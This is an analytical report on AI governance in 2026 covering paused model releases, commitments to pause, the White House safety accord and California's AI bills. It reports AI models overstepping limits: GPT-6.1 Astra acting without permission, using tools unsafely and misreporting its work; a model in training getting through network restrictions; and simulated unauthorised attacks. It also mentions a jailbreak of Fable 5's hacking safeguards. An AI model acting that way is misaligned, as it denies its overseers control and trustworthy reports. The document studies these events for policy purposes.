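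OpenAI supported this conclusion with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests were different, so both results may be right. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders decide whether to follow it, overseen by a board committee. No outsider had to agree that the safeguards were sufficient.

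OpenAI also had reasons to slow down that were unrelated to the threshold. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to go public soon, which made another accident especially damaging. Anthropic did not join the pause, saying on 14 August that its most capable models did not need one as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

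The second hold came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The new version gave up less often on difficult tasks, but it was more likely to carry on without asking permission, use outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreport what it had done. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to make a model persistent without also making it overstep, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

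The thresholds in OpenAI's framework cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. A model that misreports its work doesn't cross any of them, so OpenAI applied a standard stricter than its published one. That is encouraging, but outsiders cannot check the stricter standard because OpenAI has not published it.

OpenAI also had both commercial and safety reasons not to release the model, since few customers want an assistant that lies about what it did. The timing may have mattered too. On 20 September another OpenAI model, in training, had got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its strongest models. A few weeks later, it would have been hard to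 defend releasing a model known to overstep its instructions.

OpenAI probably gave up little. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra, continued to work on the underlying model, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### The US government suspends Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained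 available.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with hacking. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The government had not published the order when lawyers began to analyse it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented attempt to apply them to people who only use a model.

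The order stopped models more effectively than any company policy, because both models were unavailable within hours. It did much less to show that the model was dangerous, because the evidence stayed private. It also distinguished between users by nationality, although Americans can misuse a jailbreak as easily as foreigners can.

Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use the models, so it worked more like a licensing rule than a permanent ban. Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public in November, so the suspension did not keep this line of models off the market permanently.

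The episode may also have influenced OpenAI. Eight weeks after the letter, the company voluntarily told the administration about the Astra delay. It had good reason to keep officials informed, because the government had just shut down a rival's best product and was preparing its own process for reviewing models before release.

### How the promises to pause changed

The holds of 2026 took place while companies were giving themselves more freedom not to pause.

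| Company | Earlier promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fall behind | February 2026: the strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model if its risk is still "critical" after safeguards | April 2025: stop at the critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards, with freedom to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
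| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps, if safeguards are not ready | February 2025: adopting the framework's measures may depend on whether the rest of the field does |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model at the "critical" level if Meta cannot reduce the risk | July 2026: reviewers for the AI Safety Index count Meta among the companies that have weakened or dropped their promises |

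Anthropic has explained its change most fully. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. But in the 2026 version, it argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons in its announcement. The first was that tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials finished only after stronger models had appeared. The second was that the US government had lost interest in safety rules. The third was that the RAND researchers who defined the highest level of security for model weights considered that level "currently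 not possible".

The old promise was also weaker than it looked because, as GovAI points out, it had always included an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless company about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Yet people had good reason to believe the promise was firm. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic had told the British government that the promise to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. In March 2025 it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

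Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or nearly has such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but Anthropic cannot yet do the same. This resembles the stag hunt, in which a company does best to be careful only if it is confident that its rival will be too. But the policy requires a high level of confidence, and the second promise no longer applies if even one of those competitors is careless. Neither promise covers a close race against a reckless rival, the situation in which race models predict the most danger.

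Anthropic later added that the policy does not prevent it from pausing in other cases. By July 2026 the text said that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, so nobody could show that the company had broken it.

OpenAI's 2025 clause required the company to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But the critical reading *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework's standards for safeguards were too vague to show how much assurance would be enough. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, because much of it dated from 2023, when the dangers were still theoretical.

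Google DeepMind's reasoning is close to Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Hassabis, had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to the news site Semafor. Meta's reasons are less clear, and the Axios article on the reviewers' verdict quoted no explanation from the company. In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting development in both companies' frameworks, so the reviewers may have been judging later changes, or conditions so loosely worded that they no longer required much.

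GovAI disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to think it better to admit a limit than to keep a promise the company would not honour. Mowshowitz, a harsher critic, made a similar point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. This is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but as GovAI notes, an actual pause under the old policy would have been a credible warning to governments. A risk report that admits to a high risk and then justifies the release anyway would get much less attention.

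In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic did not. OpenAI still had a written duty to stop at a defined level, whereas Anthropic had removed most of its own such duties. This may not explain the difference, because the two companies had different models and OpenAI had just had a serious accident.

### Does a safety-minded leader pull the others up?

Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy, the "race to the top", by arguing that when a leading company adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers reward the company, rivals copy the practice, and the risk from the whole industry falls.

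Anthropic has often adopted safety practices before its rivals, mostly where it could afford them. In May 2025 it activated stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, at what it called a reasonable cost. It was much less willing to promise the far more expensive protections that future models might need. Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The restriction on Mythos Preview is a plausible example.

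The evidence that the market rewards such practices comes mostly from Amodei himself, who says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of them. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would lead the companies they turned down to overestimate its importance. The departures from OpenAI are better evidence that safety matters to staff, because people who resign give something up. The evidence about customers is weaker, since Amodei says only that a similar effect sometimes occurs with them.

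Copying is the easiest step to check, because the documents have dates.

| Practice | Early adopter | Later adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
| Separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
| Criteria for choosing which risks to track | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
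| Restricted access to a model's strongest hacking abilities | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, promised in September and agreed in November 2026 |
| Freedom to lower safeguards if rivals lack them | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind, February 2025; OpenAI, April 2025 |

OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards are the best-documented case of Anthropic's influence, because OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that they parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic's influence on the first safety frameworks is less certain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, credited other organisations for publishing such policies. But the evaluators who became METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government was urging every frontier developer to adopt it that autumn. Anthropic probably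 sped up the adoption of these frameworks, but OpenAI might well have written one anyway.

The last row of the table is a problem for Amodei's argument, because companies can copy exceptions as easily as safeguards. OpenAI's staff had clearly studied the Anthropic policy that contained the broader exception, since they credited it for the reports. They may not have taken the exception from it, though, since any company in a race might think of one. GovAI feared in early 2026 that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse for their own. By July, reviewers judged that all four leading American developers had retreated.

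The copied practices were also a smaller sacrifice than a real delay. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, which was expensive, Anthropic did not follow. Competition seems to spread documents, tests and access rules quite well, but there is little sign so far that it makes companies more willing to accept delays.

Nobody has measured whether the industry's overall risk has fallen. Copied safeguards should reduce it, and Anthropic reports that some rivals now use similar software to block help with biological weapons. Critics reply that a careful company near the front also speeds up the race. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview can support either view. Keeping the model from the public reduced the chance of misuse, but the results Anthropic published showed rivals how much better a model could be.

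Amodei accepts that leading has this cost. He says Anthropic has managed the tension imperfectly, but that its record supports the strategy as a whole and that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable. He also concedes that a company can push others to improve without being ahead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz emphasises this concession because it weakens the reason for racing to stay ahead. The dated cases support him a little, since OpenAI borrowed from Meta, which was far from leading, as well as from Anthropic. But a company that had fallen far behind would attract fewer of the recruits on whom Amodei's mechanism depends.

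Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out, and the new promise names no test. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to answer that question with tests and thresholds set in advance, but the tests proved too ambiguous.

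## From a staff letter in July 2026 to audit deadlines in December

In the second half of 2026, staff of AI companies asked for a way to slow the AI race, Amodei published a plan for doing so, and six companies signed a safety agreement at the White House. The order of these events does not show that each caused the next. Process tracing tests for causation by working back from an outcome through dated records and looking for the evidence each suspected cause should have left. For example, an essay cannot have caused talks that began before it appeared, but a clause that makes sense only as a response to a particular accident is good evidence that the accident mattered.

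### The staff letter of 28 July

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026). Two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter.

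The signatories asked only that the US support international work on tools for pacing. They made the request because the leading companies believe they may soon automate AI research, which could sharply speed up progress.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, and they did not propose a law, a budget, an agency or a date. The blogger Mowshowitz praised this restraint in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thought the organisers had included about as much as they could without losing signatures, partly by asking for groundwork instead of immediate action and avoiding the word "pause".

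John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Companies in a stag hunt need that reassurance. When a rival's chief scientist publicly asks for the means to slow down, they have a little more reason to expect that rival to be careful. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

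The letter was fairly clearly prompted by automated research, since that is its subject and it does not mention the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. The organisers may well have written it before the attack became widely known, since collecting more than a thousand names takes time. Others were also calling for action. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a group of economists had called for stronger regulation a few days earlier, and Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test new models before general release.

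The letter is weaker evidence of staff pressure on management than the total number of signatories suggests. Nearly half of them worked for Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed. The 330 signatories from OpenAI and 191 from Google are stronger evidence, because the heads of those companies had not yet committed to pacing.

### Amodei's September plan

The staff letter had asked for the option of slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies should now slow down.

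His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two spent on making models follow human intentions could greatly reduce the danger.

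The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need the government's help because of competition law.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

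*Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, lists the levels of agreement Amodei considered: bans on clearly dangerous uses, joint tests before release, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and a general slowdown or temporary halt. He thought a general slowdown was unlikely in the near future because a country could cheat and others might not notice.

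Amodei had signed the letter, and in this essay he uses its central phrase and links to it. But the reasons he gives are the acceleration and the attack, and his account of the attack relies on METR's investigation, published on 26 August. The investigation is therefore more likely than the letter to have changed his argument. The letter probably gave him a name for the policy and evidence that senior people at rival companies would not dismiss it.

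The essay responded to public alarm that week, which may be another reason for its timing. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* traces the alarm to a post by Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who had just resigned. Anthropic's coming share sale also gave it a reason to present itself as the responsible company.

### Support from rivals, opposition from Washington

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the plan, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk accepted all of it. Altman adopted only its first step, embedded evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything.

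Altman's promise repeats the essay's wording on access, so the essay very probably shaped it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been holding joint talks on safety for weeks by mid-September, so the essay did not start the discussion. It added a public commitment by one rival that the others had to answer.

The Trump administration relied on the argument about losing to China, according to *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026). In the week before the White House meeting, Trump was still calling reports of misbehaving agents a "HOAX" that his political opponents were exploiting.

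David Sacks, Trump's AI czar until early 2026, argued that companies should take responsibility for their own products. He thought internal controls and outside audits were far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. He has a point about the delay, since the Biden administration needed about 18 months, according to Sanger, to get China to agree to a single sentence about keeping nuclear decisions in human hands. But his objection applies to the third step of Amodei's plan, and Congress could regulate American companies without China's agreement.

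Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, put the case against slowing down more gently: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes this as the creed of the day. If customers only buy AI they trust, each company already has enough reason to be careful. This argument works for faults that customers notice, but much less well for attacks on third parties, who are not the customers. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some organisations attacked by AI models that summer never noticed. Nvidia also sells the chips that companies use to train models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

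### The White House accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk for xAI, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The text fills one page. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it, including four "layers of controls and audits":

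1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend) during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls must ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
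3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and said it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time.

The accord has no penalties, and companies do not have to publish what their auditors find. It also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both pass after very different audits. Nautilus reports that the AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky told readers the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls".

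The wording is also soft. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements for the US Treasury, points to the phrase "we believe each company should implement". He writes that government lawyers would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The companies use "will" only for their promise to meet. The closing lines, where the companies call themselves "committed to doing this", are a little firmer.

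That sentence could matter legally. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, can treat a broken public promise as deception. The vaguer the promise, the harder such a case would be. Still, on 30 September the FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they contain and disclose such incidents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

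In the two-company games, fines and information about rivals made being careful the better choice, and the accord provides neither. Its auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals learn nothing unless the company tells them. Companies also still have a financial incentive to move fast. Martin cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, and a company in that position needs each dollar spent on safety to earn as much as one spent on better models.

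### What the accord kept and what it dropped

| | Staff letter, July | Amodei's essay, September | Accord, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Develop the tools to make it possible | Slow the growth of capabilities now | Nothing |
| Outside checks | Nothing specific | Permanent evaluators with employee-like access | An external auditor or evaluator; access unspecified |
| Rivals acting together | Tools to pace the whole frontier | Common standards and limits on speed | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
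| Other countries | An international effort with US support | Agreements with authoritarian governments where possible | Nothing |
| Law | Nothing | Rules for all US frontier companies | Perhaps later |

The accord kept outside checks, which help companies prove that they are pacing, but dropped pacing itself. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, pointed out the omission. The accord also did not address the staff's single request. Talks with China around President Xi's visit a week earlier came closest to answering it, producing a plan for experts from both countries to discuss safety.

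Even on outside checks, the accord asks companies only to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator for independent assessments, and one visit a year could satisfy that. Sanger and Mehta both describe a stronger arrangement, with evaluators working inside the companies, and Sanger considers this the one respect in which the accord goes beyond the Biden commitments of 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI later went further than the clause requires under their own agreements with evaluators.

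The part about regular meetings may be more useful than it looks. Amodei had asked the government to waive the competition rules that keep rivals from cooperating on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not apply those rules to such cooperation. But the signature is not a waiver, and it would not bind a later administration or a private plaintiff.

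Fewer companies signed than in 2023. Amazon's founder, Microsoft's chief executive and two Palantir executives attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. All three companies had signed the Biden commitments, as had every company that signed this time except xAI. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 text and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the people who wrote it knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump later cancelled the order.

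### Why the accord came when it did

The summer's incidents were the clearest influence on the accord. Its first layer includes a demand that models not hack into other systems, which is hard to explain without the Hugging Face attack and the similar cases that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed. The incidents were still in the news at the signing, and OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before.

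Amodei's essay is a plausible source for the outside auditor, but The News' *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* notes that draft state and federal rules already contained such audits. The staff letter is a less likely source, since the accord contains nothing the letter requested. At most, the letter contributed indirectly, through the essay.

Politics helps to explain the date and the form. The midterm elections were on 3 November, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 22 September found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told The News that the meeting let the government appear to listen without giving up its view that regulation holds back innovation.

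The companies' interests are less clear. A short, voluntary accord suited those that wanted no regulation. AI Central argues that the signatories got less than any of them had publicly demanded, which would make the White House responsible for the accord's weakness. This fits Anthropic, whose chief executive called the accord only "a start", and OpenAI, which had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, but it fits Nvidia poorly. In July, Nvidia and other large companies had been urging Washington not to ban open-source models, and Huang did not demand more in his remarks at the signing. Most likely, the incidents made some response necessary, the election made it urgent, and the administration's resistance to regulation kept it voluntary.

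### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's call for a law

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. Amodei credits the accord with advocating steps similar to his own, then proposes five principles for legislation. The Japanese news site Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Companies would have to assess risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
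- A government body, or an outsider it approves, would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk were unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators would get employee-like access.
- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
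- Safety standards would rise with a model's abilities, and the authorities could stop a model that fell short.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

The waiting period is the closest thing in the 2026 proposals to an enforceable speed limit, and its effect depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a new model lets a company work k times as fast as the old one. During a wait of w days, the company keeps using the old model and completes work that would have taken w/k days with the new one. The wait therefore delays the company by w − w/k days, provided that the next project lasts longer than the wait. With a 60-day wait, the delay is 30 days if the new model doubles the speed of research and 54 days if it makes research ten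 times as fast. So the rule does little while AI helps only somewhat, and slows companies most when AI does nearly all the work. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version as a trial. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable successors, though it may use it for safety and security work. By the same calculation, if the model doubled the speed of research, the wait would delay Anthropic's research by a week.

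Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 further moves are under way. The company now requires its most sensitive training to run on computers with tightly restricted access. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay.

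The delay is a change of course, because Anthropic had declined to join OpenAI's pause in August, and it is the first clear case in this sequence of a company slowing down in the name of pacing. No single cause is clear from the record. Amodei had publicly argued for pacing for two and a half months, so starting the next training run on schedule would have been embarrassing. Anthropic could also bear the delay, since it had released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. In a passage that also advertised Anthropic's products, Amodei explained that the company was replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude, to improve security. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day's trading.

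### Too weak, or too good for the companies already on top

Critics who fear losing control of AI think the steps are too small. Mowshowitz wrote on 3 December that even Anthropic's standard, the "top" it hopes to pull its rivals towards, is "woefully inadequate". The numbers partly support him. At the pace METR measured, 1.9 times the earlier one, Anthropic gains nearly 11 extra months of progress a year. Stopping all work on improving its models for six weeks would lose only about a quarter of that gain, and the actual delay stops much less work. Rivals have not visibly slowed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

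Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a delay may be expensive for one company and make little difference to the danger. That is why he wants a law that binds all the companies.

Other critics think the companies gain too much. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let the leaders shut out newcomers. He also sees the regulator as a single point of failure, since Amodei proposes nothing to keep its officials in check. AI Central makes a similar complaint about the accord, arguing that if Congress turned the four layers into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller developers and those who release their models openly would have to build everything from scratch. Andrew Ferguson,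 the FTC's chairman, has described the safety campaign as a moat against competitors.

The objection is stronger against the accord than against the November principles. The signatories gave up very little in September, so a law modelled on the accord would place almost no burden on them. AI Central exaggerates when it claims that all six already had every layer, since reviewers for the AI Safety Index found large gaps in xAI's testing, but its main point holds. Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would probably not cover a video start-up. The waiting period would most restrict whoever had just made the biggest advance, and give the others time to catch up. A well-funded newcomer approaching the frontier would still have reason to complain.

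The Commerce Department kept its evidence against Claude Fable 5 private in June, which makes Le Pogam's worry about the regulator harder to dismiss. Amodei answers that the authorities should act under clear procedures. A law would have to define those procedures and a company's right to appeal.

### The deadlines

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX representing its AI business, xAI. They set deadlines for the accord's layers, which previously had none. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent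 board committee meet to review compliance.

The meeting took place a month after the midterms, and the White House was still working on the accord, which suggests that it was more than an election gesture. The officials and companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries relevant to cryptography, so a new security worry may have helped to maintain interest in the subject. Amodei had published his second essay three days earlier, but the milestones include none of his new proposals.

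The dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. The gaps critics found in September remain. Each company writes its own minimum standards, the White House announced no penalty for missing a date, and the auditors' findings can stay private. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed terms with outside evaluators in October and November, so they have little new to do by the December deadline, while Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have more.

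## Bills, laws and the groups behind them

Unlike the White House accord, a statute can impose penalties. Legislatures also leave better records than private negotiators do. Legislatures publish dated drafts and votes, and California's also publishes a list of each bill's supporters and opponents. These records show fairly clearly who wanted a law and what they gave up to pass it, but they are weaker evidence of whether the law changed what companies do.

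### How SB 1047 became SB 53

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the outside groups that propose it and help pass it are its sponsors. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of a San Francisco research non-profit; Encode, a youth-led group then called Encode Justice; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

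SB 1047 would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training, be able to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state attorney general could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

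Much of the industry objected, and Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. He replaced a planned regulatory agency with a smaller board and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. The Assembly then passed it 49 to 15. Elon Musk supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, criticised it as a threat to innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

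Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules to be based on evidence, and objected to applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems.

He then asked a group of experts to recommend another approach. Their June 2025 report favoured "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and the state checks these disclosures. Wiener based SB 53 on the report. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project, a policy non-profit, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for senators, lists 48 supporters and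 eight opponents. The Action Fund is not among the supporters, the opponents are all business associations, and neither list includes a frontier developer.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Adopt it before training and send it to the attorney general | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
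| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to switch models off | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Required | Developers must describe their approach to outside assessment |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Must have safeguards too | No duties |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | The Office of Emergency Services collects reports and the attorney general enforces |

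Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 casts doubt on his first reason for the veto. The new law uses the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill and adds a revenue test, so it probably covers fewer companies. His wish for evidence is more consistent with SB 53, which sets no safety standard and exists largely to gather information. A simpler explanation, that the industry's objections persuaded him, also fits better, because the dropped provisions were the ones most likely to cost companies money.

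SB 53 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. The committee's analysis includes a letter from supporters about an earlier draft, in which companies reported incidents to the attorney general, who could also change which developers the law covered. In the final text, the Department of Technology can only recommend such changes to the legislature. The Senate approved the bill 37 to 0 in May 2025, before the Assembly added the safety duties. With those duties included, it passed the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

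*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. Wiener took the loss of mandatory audits calmly, predicting in February 2026 that they could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

### What SB 53 requires

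The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, protect unreleased weights and handle the risks of using their models internally. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. The largest must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they agree another schedule. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish staff who report it.

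SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without explanation. SB 53 still allows a company to weaken its framework, but the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to it, and about 0.02% of the $4.6 billion that Anthropic reportedly earned in 2025. A fine that small would rarely outweigh what these companies gain from going faster. For most violations, only the attorney general can sue. His department expected to need eight more staff, at about $2 million a year.

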